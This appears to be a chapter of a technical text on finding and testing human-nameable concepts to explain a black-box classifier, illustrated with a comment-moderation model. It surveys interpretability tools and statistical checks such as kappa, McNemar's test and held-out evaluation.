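The surrogate can't use a new concept until the staff have a detector for it. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a tool for both naming concepts and building detectors for them. It cuts pictures into patches and places patches with similar activations close together. Colours show where the explained model's prediction differs from the true label. For example, a user who notices a cluster of orange and black stripes among the mistakes can name it and start labelling patches. To study a gap in an explanation, the staff would instead colour the cases where the surrogate's prediction differs from the model's.

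The labelling uses active learning, in which each round of training helps decide what a person should label next. In the main version, the user picks ten patches that show the concept and ten that don't. The tool trains a small network on the patches' activations and uses it to give every patch a score from 0 to 1 for the concept. The user looks for patches that the network scores confidently but wrongly, adds four examples of each kind and trains it again. After three of these rounds, the user has labelled 44 patches. Training takes about 50 seconds a round on an ordinary graphics card. The user can stop when nearly all the high-scoring patches show the concept and the low-scoring ones don't.

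This makes the user apply the name to patches outside the original cluster. Someone who named a cluster "stripes" may find that the detector gives high scores to orange fur without stripes, and then has to decide whether the detector or the name is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested the detectors on patches from a model that finds lost cargo and other obstacles on roads. For the category "standard objects", about 80 of the 100 highest-scoring patches were correct, although the user had labelled only about 3 per cent of the data. For toy cars, fewer than half were correct beyond the first 50 patches, even when the detector was trained on all the data.

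The road model's activations seem to have been the main problem. With activations from a general image classifier instead, the share of correct patches in the top 50 rose from about 40 to 70 per cent for toy cars, and from about 50 to 90 per cent for dogs. The road model only had to distinguish obstacles, road and background, so it had little need to represent a dog differently from a toy car. The failure also helps explain the road model, because a concept is less likely to be driving a model's outputs if its detector works on another network's activations but fails on that model's.

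In one of the paper's example scenarios, a user notices that the road model sometimes misses an object in the shadow of a tree, trains a "shadow" detector and finds that the model does worse on pictures with shadows. The researchers then added artificial shadows to the training pictures. The overlap between the predicted and true areas of lost cargo rose from 50.6 to 53.1 per cent, and from 57.4 to 58.6 per cent for a second model. These gains are small, and the comparison was with models trained without the added shadows, so other changes in brightness might have helped as much.

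The scenarios show what someone can do with the tool, but not how often people would name a pattern correctly. The only outside feedback came from one computer-vision expert who watched a walk-through and thought the tool had great potential for collecting similar difficult cases.

### Naming what changed in a generated image

To name a cluster or a direction, people have to work out what many different examples share. Another method uses a generative model to alter a single picture until the classifier's output changes, and a person then compares the two versions. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from marks that resemble it. Dermatologists translated the changes in the generated pictures into medically meaningful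 features. They were explaining the classifiers' outputs, whether or not those outputs were correct.

The two versions differ only where the generator changed something, so they have far fewer irrelevant differences than two unrelated photographs. But the generator may make several changes at once. If it darkens a mole and reddens the skin around it, people can't tell from the pair which change altered the output.

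The answers also depend on who is asked. Dermatologists have words for patterns of pigment that other people would only describe as "darker". But they may ignore a change in lighting because it has no medical meaning, even if the classifier responds to it. Researchers should therefore ask for every visible change and consider medical relevance afterwards.

Experts can also find a generated picture realistic without naming anything in it. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* describes an algorithm that can add signs of disease to a photograph of a healthy retina, while preserving features such as the blood vessels, until a classifier changes its decision. Experts judged the results realistic. Realism matters because obvious flaws would distract people from the change that altered the output, but it doesn't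 show that experts would describe that change in the same way.

The staff could have a language model reword a flagged comment as little as possible until the comment model stops flagging it. In "Another family of lamplighters on our street", replacing "lamplighters" with "musicians" might be enough. Participants can easily see which word changed, but they still have to decide how general the name should be. The name could cover only that word, any code word for a group of people, or any rare word for an occupation.

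### When a fluent name doesn't fit

People usually name a pattern from the examples that activate it most, and the name may not fit other examples. De Santis and colleagues represent each of their classifier's concepts by the seven training pictures that activate it most. The pictures for one concept show trucks, but the concept is also active in a picture of a turtle.

Language models have far more internal patterns than people could name from scratch. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for exploring a small language model with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given piece of text. The model had 26 layers with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 in total. Another language model had already written a short description of each feature from the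 texts that activated it most, so users began by checking a name instead of inventing one.

One user examined a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool plots how strongly each text activates a feature against how close the text's meaning is to the description. A text that scores high on one measure and low on the other suggests that the description is wrong or incomplete. One of the strongly activating texts used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature apparently responds to the word itself as well as to vegetation. Another feature responded to the names of superheroes, but the texts that activated it most were about unrelated things. Someone who had tried only superhero names could easily have named the feature "superheroes".

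Twelve computer-science students then tested the tool. They had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. On average, they rated the statement that the detailed view helped them understand what features mean 4.42 out of 5. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the students' interpretations were correct, and a plausible but wrong description could have earned a high rating. The students also weren't trying to explain any particular outputs, so the study doesn't show whether the features they found would supply the concepts missing from an explanation.

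The comment staff could run into the same problem with their group of 60 comments. All 60 contain the coded slur, but suppose 50 are also complaints about new neighbours. Participants who don't know the code may call the pattern "complaints about neighbours", which sounds sensible and fits most of the examples. They won't be able to tell that this is wrong from the highest-scoring comments alone, but if they see comments from the whole range of scores, as in Parikh and Grauman's displays, they should also find complaints about neighbours at the low end and look for another answer.

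The usual risk with contrast pairs is that people name a real difference that the model ignores. The staff can check that a pattern taken from the activations correlates with the model's outputs before they show it to anyone, but people may then name something else that the examples share. The two methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, if all 12 comments in the smaller group mention the same town, participants who see them together will probably notice it, even if they would have missed it in a single pair.

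Contrast pairs require only the model's inputs and outputs. Finding directions or clusters in the activations requires access to the model's internals, which a company may not give to outside users. Pairs are also the better choice for the eight flagged comments that the clustering algorithm could not place, since those comments have no group for participants to name.

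## Testing a proposed term before adding it

If the staff show 100 pairs to three people each, they get 300 free-text answers. Many answers are the same idea in different words, such as "it's about someone famous" and "celebrity". Others are about politicians or comments typed in capitals. Suppose nobody in this first round knows that "lamplighters" is a coded slur, so nobody mentions it. The staff now have to turn the answers into concepts that people can label consistently, and find out which concepts help predict the model's outputs.

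### From an answer to a definition

The staff first merge synonyms. For example, they can replace "someone famous" and "celebrity" with "names a public figure". "Mentions a politician" should stay separate for now, because a footballer is a public figure but not a politician. If the staff can't tell whether two terms mean the same thing, they can have people label the same 100 comments for each term. If the two sets of labels differ no more than two people's labels for a single term would, the staff can merge the terms.

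In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) kept near-duplicates when they looked for concepts that influenced seven language models' decisions about job, loan and university applications. Gender appears six times in their hiring results, because some edits changed an applicant's pronouns, some the first name, and some a phrase such as "male Director". One model, Claude Sonnet 4, favoured female candidates by between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points, depending on the version of the concept. One reason to keep near-duplicates in an audit is that different wordings may capture different aspects of a concept. But if a vocabulary contains both "celebrity" and "public figure", deleting either one hardly makes predictions worse, and the staff could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

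Next, the staff write a definition that settles the borderline cases:

> The comment identifies a living person whom most adults in the country would recognise. Count nicknames and misspelt names. Count an office if only one person holds it, such as "the Prime Minister". Do not count parties, companies, fictional characters or other users of this site.

People rarely think of all the borderline cases on their own. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that splits a concept into things to include and exclude, shows the user borderline images, and revises the definition after the user labels them. Nine people each spent one session with the tool and one searching for images by hand. When searching by hand, they tried an average of 7.3 queries and tended to stay with one kind of ambiguity. For example, one person kept looking for healthy food served with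 fried food. When using the tool, participants also considered pictures in which the food was not the main subject or was still being prepared.

The target in this study was each participant's own idea of the concept. For "paid to play", a kind of misleading advertisement, the tool improved the resulting classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 11 points, compared with 8 for searching by hand. For "healthy food", the score rose 10 points with the tool and fell 3 by hand, but the manual group started at 0.82 and the tool group at 0.48, so the manual group had much less room to improve. The comparison is weak evidence for the tool because each method had only nine sessions, split between two concepts. Wang and colleagues also stress that people's understanding of a concept shifts as they see more examples. The staff should therefore redo any labels made before the definition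 last changed.

Two people then label the same 200 comments without seeing each other's answers or the model's outputs. Cohen's kappa rescales their agreement so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the labellers agree on 92 per cent of comments and each finds a public figure in 20 per cent. Then p_e is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so kappa is 0.24/0.32 = 0.75. In a study by Arcuschin and colleagues, two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.737 when they judged whether a model's written reasoning cited a concept.

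For a vaguer term such as "sounds hostile", labellers might agree on 72 per cent of comments, with each saying yes to 40 per cent. Kappa would then be only 0.42. The staff should read the disagreements, tighten the definition and try again on new comments, or drop the term. A term explains little to people who apply it differently, even if one labeller's answers predict the model's outputs well.

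### Building a detector

Hand labels are enough for a trial on a thousand comments, but the staff need a detector to apply the concept to all the site's traffic. In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), 14 volunteers each built a detector for one visual concept, such as "gourmet tuna", without doing any machine-learning work. Each volunteer typed phrases for what counted ("seared tuna") and what didn't ("canned tuna"). Software found matching images, the volunteer rated 100 of them, and a small network was trained on the ratings. In each of five further rounds, the volunteer rated the 100 images the network was least certain about. The process took 600 ratings and an average of 24 minutes. The detectors performed 16 per cent better than a method that only compared images with the concept's name.

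The team also trained detectors on crowdworkers' ratings. The workers' instructions included difficult cases that the volunteers had pointed out, and each label was the majority vote of three workers. On the seven hardest concepts, detectors trained on a volunteer's 600 ratings did better than those trained on 3,000 crowd labels. On some easy concepts, such as hair colouring, the crowd labels worked better.

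The volunteers also labelled the test images, so a detector scored well if it agreed with their personal view of the concept. One of them, for example, counted stop signs in real traffic but not in drawings or posters. This test suits someone building a private search tool, but an explanation has other readers. The staff should therefore take most labels from several people who have read the definition, and use the proposer's labels to check that the definition matches what the proposer meant. Stretcu and colleagues also warn against testing a detector on ratings held back from its own training set. The images behind those ratings come from the same searches as the training images, so they contain no new kinds of example and make the detector look better than it is.

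#### Labelling words instead of examples

When data consists of words or codes, people can say which words or codes belong to a concept instead of labelling whole examples. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, define a concept as a list of features and count it as present if any feature on the list is present. In medical records, "anxiety" might start with the code for generalised anxiety. The software then proposes further features, such as the drug lorazepam, and the user accepts or rejects each one.

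To choose a proposal, the software finds the 5 per cent of untried features that would most improve prediction, then picks the one most similar to those the user has already accepted. Similarity matters because a feature can improve prediction without belonging to the concept. If anxiety and insomnia have the same effect on the outcome, adding insomnia codes to "anxiety" improves prediction but mixes the two concepts. In an artificial example where two concepts had the same effect, a search guided only by prediction kept proposing features that belonged to the other concept. The staff could have the same problem if they extended "names a public figure" with any word that improves the surrogate's predictions. The software might propose "election", which the staff should reject because it doesn't name a person.

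Lage and Doshi-Velez predicted true labels and simulated the user's answers. With ten proposals per concept, their concept values were right 71 per cent of the time on restaurant reviews and 78 per cent on psychiatric records, compared with 61 and 60 per cent for a method that learned from labelled examples.

*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) adapted this approach to explain the outputs of a random forest. The forest sorted patients into low and high risk of death, using data from 34,212 people who had taken a treadmill test. For each patient, the paper's method, CLEF, sampled 1,000 others, gave similar patients more weight, and fitted a small surrogate model to the forest's outputs. Al-Mallah listed the features that belonged to five concepts, such as hypertension and fitness, and a simulated clinician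 accepted any proposal on the list.

CLEF's surrogates matched the forest 87 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent when the concepts came from labelled patients. The paper doesn't report how often a constant guess would have matched the forest, so these figures can't be converted to completeness. CLEF's concept values were 98 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent for those from labelled patients, but the simulated clinician never accepted a wrong feature, and a real one might. The paper also includes a small study with real people, using data with a planted error that made diabetes seem to protect patients. All 25 participants with valid responses spotted the error when they saw CLEF's concepts, and 80 per cent spotted it when they saw individual features.

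An accurate detector isn't enough to justify adding a concept, because the concept may be redundant. "Cardiometabolic", one of the five concepts, applies on Al-Mallah's list exactly when "obesity/diabetes" or "dyslipidemia" does. Adding it to a lookup table that already has those two would therefore gain nothing, however well it predicts by itself.

### Measuring the gain given the terms already held

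The staff therefore measure how much a term adds to the vocabulary they already have. If A(V) is the number of matches with vocabulary V, the gain from term t is

gain(t | V) = A(V with t) − A(V)

As before, they choose the surrogate's entries on one set of comments and count matches on another. If they used the same comments for both, even a meaningless term could seem to help.

Suppose labellers mark the old and new concepts in 1,000 fresh comments, and that the three original concepts again match the model on 820, with the same number of comments in each row as before. "Names a public figure" changes the surrogate's prediction in three places:

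| Row | Comments naming a public figure | Flagged | Let through | Old prediction | New prediction | Change in matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 30 | 2 | 28 | Flag | Let through | +26 |
| Profanity | 40 | 2 | 38 | Flag | Let through | +36 |
| Insult, profanity | 10 | 1 | 9 | Flag | Let through | +8 |
| Total | 80 | 5 | 75 | | | +70 |

The model apparently allows insults and swearing when a comment is about someone famous. Adding the new term raises agreement from 820 to 890 and completeness from 0.55 to 0.725. It fixes 75 mismatches and breaks 5 matches, for a net gain of 70 with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 17.

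The same term would look useless if it were tested without the other concepts. Another 100 comments name a public figure but contain no insult, profanity or threat, and the model lets 96 of them through. Of the 820 comments that don't name a public figure, it lets through 429 and flags 391. A surrogate with only this term would predict "let through" in both groups and match the model on 600 comments, the same number as if it always predicted "let through". Staff who tested each term by itself would therefore reject their best one.

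"Mentions a politician" has the opposite problem:

| Term | Matches with the three original concepts | Gain | Further gain after "names a public figure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a public figure | 890 | 70 | – |
| Mentions a politician | 880 | 60 | 2 |
| All capitals | 823 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the gain of 60 comes from comments that "names a public figure" already accounts for. The 2 extra matches come from comments such as "that crook at the town hall", which mention a politician without identifying a well-known person. Adding up the separate gains would give a total of 950 for the first two terms, but together they reach only 892. The staff should therefore add the term with the largest gain, then measure all the others again. They should also try adding terms in pairs, in case two of them work only together.

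The gain from "all capitals" could easily be due to chance. If the term fixes 10 mismatches and breaks 7 matches, a split at least that uneven would occur about 63 per cent of the time if each change were equally likely to help or hurt.

All these figures use hand labels, and a detector will do worse. Suppose it misses a tenth of the 80 comments in the first table and wrongly finds a public figure in 5 per cent of the other 240 comments in those rows. The misses would lose about 7 matches and the false alarms about 10, reducing the gain from 70 to about 52. The staff should report both gains, because the difference shows how much a better detector could recover.

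### Changing only the concept

A term can improve the surrogate just because it tends to occur with something else that affects the model. Comments about public figures might use longer sentences, for example, and the model might be responding to sentence length.

To test whether the concept influences the model's output or only predicts it, the staff edit comments so that only the concept changes. They can take 200 comments that contain an insult or profanity and write two versions of each, one about a well-known senator and one about a private person. They use these comments because the model lets most others through regardless of whom they mention.

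Among the unedited comments in the three rows above, the model flags 6 per cent of those that name a public figure and 94 per cent of the rest, a difference of 88 points. Suppose that in 150 of the 200 pairs it flags only the version about the private person, in 2 it flags only the version about the senator, and in 48 it treats both alike. The edit then changes the flagging rate by (150 − 2)/200, or 74 points. Naming a public figure would account for most of the 88-point difference, and other properties of such comments might account for the rest. If the model had treated the two versions differently in only a few pairs, about equally in each direction, the staff could keep the term as a predictor but shouldn't say that the model responds to it.

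Arcuschin and colleagues apply McNemar's test to pairs like these. It ignores pairs with the same output and compares the number that changed in one direction, b, with the number that changed in the other, c:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur about 5 per cent of the time by chance. Suppose the staff retype 200 comments in capitals, and the model starts flagging 30 of them and stops flagging 2. The value is then (30 − 2)²/(30 + 2) = 24.5, so capitals clearly influence the model, even though the term adds only 3 matches. The gain is small because few people type whole comments in capitals. The staff might leave the term out of a general explanation but still mention it to a user whose comment the model flagged because it was in capitals.

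Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by giving a model hidden instructions to favour or penalise certain concepts without disclosing this. The method found 34 of the 40 planted influences and got the direction right each time.

A surrogate fitted to ordinary examples may predict the effects of edits badly, even if its fidelity on ordinary examples is high. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambience or noise) had been different. Five workers labelled each of the 15,089 texts in the finished collection. The researchers ran models that predict a review's rating on the original and edited versions, then tested whether explanation methods could predict the change in output. The methods included TCAV and a logistic-regression surrogate that used only concept values.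 Most could not beat a simple baseline that found another real review with the concept values the edited one should have and used the model's output for that review.

### What an edit can disturb

An edit usually changes more than one thing. Replacing a senator with "my neighbour Tom" may also alter the comment's length, the person's apparent gender and whether a complaint about taxes makes sense. The staff can vary the names and include control edits that swap one private person for another. If the control edits change the output nearly as often as the edits that replace a famous person, the model is reacting to something other than fame.

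Automatic edits also need checking. Arcuschin and colleagues used one language model to write the edits and another to judge whether each edit changed anything besides the intended concept. This check removed 42 per cent of the candidate concepts. The judge's ratings were within one point of human ratings 80 per cent of the time, so some flawed edits probably got through.

Even when an edit is clean, the proposed term may be the wrong name for the concept. In the same study, the model QwQ-32B's acceptance rate for job applicants was 4 percentage points higher when their CVs mentioned Spanish, though the job didn't require it. A follow-up suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnic or cultural background and not just to the ability to speak another language, so "speaks Spanish" was too narrow a name.

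In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a correction for side effects that occur in every rewrite. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers, and used another language model to change properties such as sentiment. The rewrites also tended to fix typos, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling. They instead rewrite the text a second time to restore the original sentiment, then compare the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling.

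For example, suppose the comment model gives a misspelt insult about a senator a score of 0.35. A rewrite that changes the target to a private person also corrects the spelling, and it scores 0.62. A second rewrite changes the target back to the senator but keeps the corrected spelling, and it scores 0.30. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.27, while comparing it with the second rewrite gives 0.32, because correcting the spelling lowered the score by 0.05.

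The proof for double rewriting assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and that those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the concept is present. The second assumption is doubtful for yes-or-no outputs, since fixing a typo changes the output only if it moves the score across the cut-off, so the staff should use the model's numerical score if they can get it. Double rewriting also doesn't help when the side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite, as when every senator's name is longer than every neighbour's.

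### False gains from testing many terms

The more terms the staff try on one set of comments, the larger the best gain is likely to be by chance. Suppose 40 useless terms each change the surrogate's prediction on 36 comments, and each change is as likely to repair a mismatch as to break a match. The gains will average 0 with a standard deviation of √36 = 6, but the largest of the 40 will average about 13, more than four times the gain from "all capitals". If the staff test each term at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one useless term passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent, assuming the tests are independent.

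One remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of terms, so with 40 terms, each would have to pass at 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Arcuschin and colleagues apply it across all the concepts they test, and tighten the early thresholds further because they check the results several times as data comes in. They also used only 30 applications per task to come up with concepts, and between 766 and 2,500 to test them. Stricter thresholds can cause the test to miss real but small effects.

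Even with a stricter threshold, the measured gain from a useful term will usually be too large, because terms that pass tend to be those that got lucky on that particular set. A stricter threshold also doesn't account for informal choices, such as rewriting a definition three times and keeping the version that scored best.

The staff can deal with both problems by splitting their comments into three sets. They use the first to fit the detectors and the surrogate, and the second to compare terms and revise definitions. They don't use the third until they have finalized the vocabulary, the detectors and the surrogate, and then they measure agreement on it once. A useless term that gained 13 matches on the second set will, on average, gain none on the third.

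The staff should report the result from the third set even if it is disappointing. If they dropped a term and measured again on the same set, they would be using it to choose terms, and its figure would start to be inflated like the others. They should draw new comments for the next round. The site receives new comments every day, so most of the work is labelling them.

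## Using language models, concept banks or unnamed variables instead

With "names a public figure" in the vocabulary, the surrogate matches the comment model on 890 of 1,000 comments. Sixty of the 110 mismatches contain the coded slur, which nobody in the first round recognised. Before recruiting more participants, the staff could try to reduce the mismatches with software. A language model can propose terms, or an algorithm can search existing words or patterns. The staff can also stop trying to name what is still missing and let the surrogate learn extra, unnamed variables. Most tests of these methods measured how well they predicted true labels, not a model's outputs.

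### Asking a language model for terms

A language model can write hundreds of plausible concepts in advance, but each one then needs a detector, and the list may still lack the concept that matters. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, start with about five concepts and keep replacing them. Their method, BC-LLM, builds a bottleneck model for a true label, such as whether a patient will return to hospital:

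1. A language model writes short phrases about each example, such as "chronic kidney disease". A simple classifier finds the phrases that best predict the label, and the language model turns them into the first yes-or-no concepts.
2. The program removes one concept and draws a random half of the examples. It uses a classifier with the remaining concepts and all the phrases to find the phrases that add most to the prediction. These indicate what the remaining concepts miss.
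3. The language model reads those phrases and proposes several replacements. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
4. The language model answers each proposed question for every example.
5. The program picks one proposal, favouring those that predict well, and compares the old and new vocabularies on the other half of the examples.

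The program works through all the concepts in this way five times. In the simplest version, it accepts a proposal with probability

min(1, P(held-out labels | new vocabulary) / P(held-out labels | old vocabulary))

The method always accepts a replacement concept that makes the held-out labels more likely, and it has a 50% chance of accepting one that makes them half as likely. It therefore produces a collection of vocabularies, and a concept that appears in most of them has more support than one that appears in a few.

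The language model gets only some of the labels before proposing concepts, because many of its proposals would be irrelevant without any labels, and the program needs the rest to check the proposals. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method settles on the best concepts as the data grow, even if the language model's initial assumptions are poor. For 1,000 comments and five concepts, the method would need about 25,000 queries, each covering a batch of proposals.

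In one test, BC-LLM had to tell apart the species within each of 37 bird families. The language model wasn't told that the labels were species.

| Source of the concepts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0 |
| 312 attributes labelled by people | 65.8 |
| Language model, one round of proposals from phrases | 64.0 |
| 370 concepts that a language model wrote beforehand | 55.5 |
| Language model shown misclassified examples | 53.8 |
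| No concepts (standard image network) | 66.4 |

The margins of error are about 5 to 8 points, so BC-LLM's lead over the human attributes could easily be due to chance. The poor result for misclassified examples is more surprising, because the comment staff also show people errors and ask what is missing. The language model in this baseline received only a few errors per round and couldn't revise concepts from earlier rounds. A summary of a whole group of cases seems to work better, as it did for FeatureInsight's users. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be able to process many more examples at once.

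BC-LLM can also recover known concepts. Feng and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from five facts in hospital notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcomes as well as a model that received the true concepts. But a language model can easily put these facts into words, and the causes of a model's mistakes may be harder to describe.

To explain the comment model, the staff would replace the true label with the model's output. They should also avoid telling the language model what the output means, because it may then propose sensible reasons to remove a comment, as participants do. Feng and colleagues suggest hiding the outcome whenever prior knowledge might mislead.

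"Lamplighters" should then rank high among the phrases, as it would in a word count. Adding the question "Does the comment mention lamplighters?" would raise agreement from 890 to 950. But if the language model described those comments only as "complaint about new neighbours" in the first step, the word "lamplighters" would never reach the later steps.

### Searching a bank of words

An algorithm can instead learn what is missing as a vector and look for a word afterwards. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with CLIP, a model that gives a picture and a fitting description similar vectors. If f is a picture's vector and w is a word's, the product w · f measures how well the word fits the picture. Their method, Res-CBM, starts with a few hundred words and adds a small number of unnamed vectors, such as 10 or 15:

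prediction = A(W · f) + B(U · f)

W contains the vectors of the named words, U contains the unnamed vectors, and A and B are linear classifiers. In each training step, the program first adjusts A to predict the true label from the named words alone. It then holds A fixed and adjusts B and U to reduce the remaining errors, so that the unnamed vectors represent information missing from the named words.

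The program next replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. It trains a new vector to predict the label, but penalises it for being unlike the words in a larger bank of nouns and adjectives. The penalty is 1 minus the vector's average similarity to its five nearest words. With only the nearest word, the vector would tend to get stuck there, and with many, it would drift between them. The nearby words then suggest a name for the vector.

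Res-CBM learned to separate hawthorns from peaches after finding "rough", and honeybees from dragonflies after finding "nectar". Roughness is visible in a photograph, but nectar usually isn't, so the "nectar" vector may respond to the flowers that honeybees sit on. A person who looked at the pictures might have called it "on a flower".

The table shows the percentage of true labels that each classifier predicted correctly.

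| Pictures | Res-CBM before the search | Res-CBM after the search | Bottleneck with human-labelled attributes | Classifier without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 43.6 | 66.2 | 55.4 | 73.9 |
| Birds | 59.9 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 72.1 |
| Average of six sets | 58.1 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 77.1 |

On average, the new words closed 63 per cent of the gap with the classifier without concepts, but on birds they closed only 21 per cent. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to choose a bank for closely related categories, and suggest that common words may not capture the differences. They recommend a specialised bank, which someone would have to write. A bank of common nouns might contain "lamplighter", but not the meaning the site's users have given the word.

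High accuracy from the raw scores of a thousand words is poor evidence that the words explain anything. As Shang and colleagues point out, the products can determine the picture's whole vector if the bank has at least as many independent words as the vector has dimensions. A linear classifier could then do as well as if it had received f directly, even if none of the words were relevant to the task.

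### Choosing patterns where the explanation disagrees with the model

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) search patterns in a network's activations, so they don't need a word bank. The patterns come from a sparse autoencoder, like the features in ConceptViz. They call the black-box classifier the teacher and the small concept-based classifier the student. Unlike BC-LLM and Res-CBM, AnyBottle selects concepts to explain the teacher's outputs.

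In each round, the program fits the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the concepts it has already chosen, and finds the inputs where the fit is worst. For those inputs, it compares the parts that influenced the teacher with the parts that influenced the student. It then makes a shortlist of patterns that are active in parts that only the teacher used, and gives each one the score

s = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

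Here, for each input, c lists the pattern's strength and R lists the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts don't explain. Suppose the comment surrogate gives each of the 60 comments with the slur a 0.16 chance of a flag. The model flags them all, so R is 0.84 for each. A yes-or-no pattern that picks out exactly those comments scores 60 × 0.84/√60, or 6.5, while one that picks out only five of them scores 1.9. The program adds the pattern with the highest score, retrains the student and repeats. It stops when the student's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, several rounds bring no improvement, no good candidate remains, or it reaches a set number of rounds.

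On a dataset of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, AnyBottle added a concept for toothed chains in the eleventh round, which helped it recognise chainsaws. In the fifteenth, it added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher, while random selection used 231 concepts and was 2.1 points less accurate. AnyBottle's selection helps, but even random selection came close to the teacher's accuracy, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the chosen concepts are the right explanation.

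The accuracy figures also don't measure fidelity to the teacher. Stammer and colleagues use the teacher's outputs to select the concepts, but train the final classifier on true labels. On one set of sentences from medical abstracts, a weak language-model teacher did only slightly better than chance, and AnyBottle beat it by 15.9 percentage points. If each class counts equally, the two must have disagreed on at least 15.9 per cent of sentences. Those disagreements make AnyBottle a better classifier but a worse explanation of the teacher. The comment staff would need to use the model's outputs to fit the final surrogate as well as to select the concepts.

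The patterns are named only after the selection is over. For the text datasets, one language model described each pattern from the documents that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict how strongly other documents would activate it. With the stronger teachers, the average correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for medical sentences. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so a surrogate that used the descriptions instead of the patterns could be much less accurate.

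AnyBottle also can't select a pattern that the sparse autoencoder didn't learn, even if the teacher depends on it. Even after the staff have added every pattern in the pool that helps, the vocabulary may still be incomplete. Bhan and colleagues' CT-CBM, a 2025 method for text, also picks from patterns found without human labels. According to Stammer and colleagues, it stops when an unnamed side channel levels off.

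### Leaving the remainder unnamed

The quickest way to close a gap is to let the classifier learn extra variables without asking what they mean. This is the side channel that Koh and colleagues suggested, which may keep a concept's old value after a user corrects it. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by modelling how the named and unnamed variables vary together. When a user corrects the named variables to z, the method changes the expected values of the unnamed ones from μᵣ to

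μᵣ + Σᵣc Σcc⁻¹ (z − μc)

Here μc is the earlier prediction for the named variables, Σcc describes how they vary together, and Σᵣc describes how they vary with the unnamed ones. If there is one variable of each kind, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, raising the named variable by 2 raises the unnamed one by 1.2. If the covariance were 0, the correction would not change the unnamed variable.

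Marcou and colleagues tested the method on birds with 22 of the usual 112 concepts, and on 50 kinds of animal with 9 of the usual 85. They added 20 unnamed yes-or-no variables. The table gives the percentage of true labels predicted correctly before any corrections.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts only | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| Named concepts and 20 unnamed variables | 68.2 | 91.8 |
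| Ordinary network | 64.8 | 92.5 |

With the full lists and no unnamed variables, the same kind of model scored 71.3 per cent on birds and 91.9 per cent on animals. The unnamed variables therefore recovered 86 per cent of the accuracy lost by shortening the bird list and nearly all of that lost by shortening the animal list.

The unnamed variables greatly improve prediction without improving the explanation. Twenty yes-or-no variables allow about a million combinations, and eight would be enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code. The model could therefore use them to encode the answer without representing any property of a bird that a person would recognise. Marcou and colleagues leave interpreting the variables to future work, though they hope the covariances will help.

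Using many unnamed variables can make it useless to correct the named concepts, but this depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers used 500 unnamed variables without special training, correcting the named concepts hardly changed the accuracy on birds. When they also trained the model to predict well after corrections, the corrections had a large effect.

Unnamed variables can still help the comment staff measure how much the named concepts miss. Suppose a surrogate with the four named concepts matches the model on 890 comments, and one with extra learned variables matches it on 970. The text then contains information that could fix at least 80 more mismatches. The staff should report 890 as the explanation's fidelity and 970 separately, since nobody can yet say in words what accounts for the difference.

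### A test with a known missing concept

In real data, nobody knows for certain which concept is missing. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using pictures of invented robots, which a model must classify as Glorps or Drents. The researchers wrote the rule themselves. A closed mouth, a round head, a round body, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points, and pointed feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2. Robots with more than 16.5 points are nearly always Glorps. A model given every feature would be right 99 per cent of the time.

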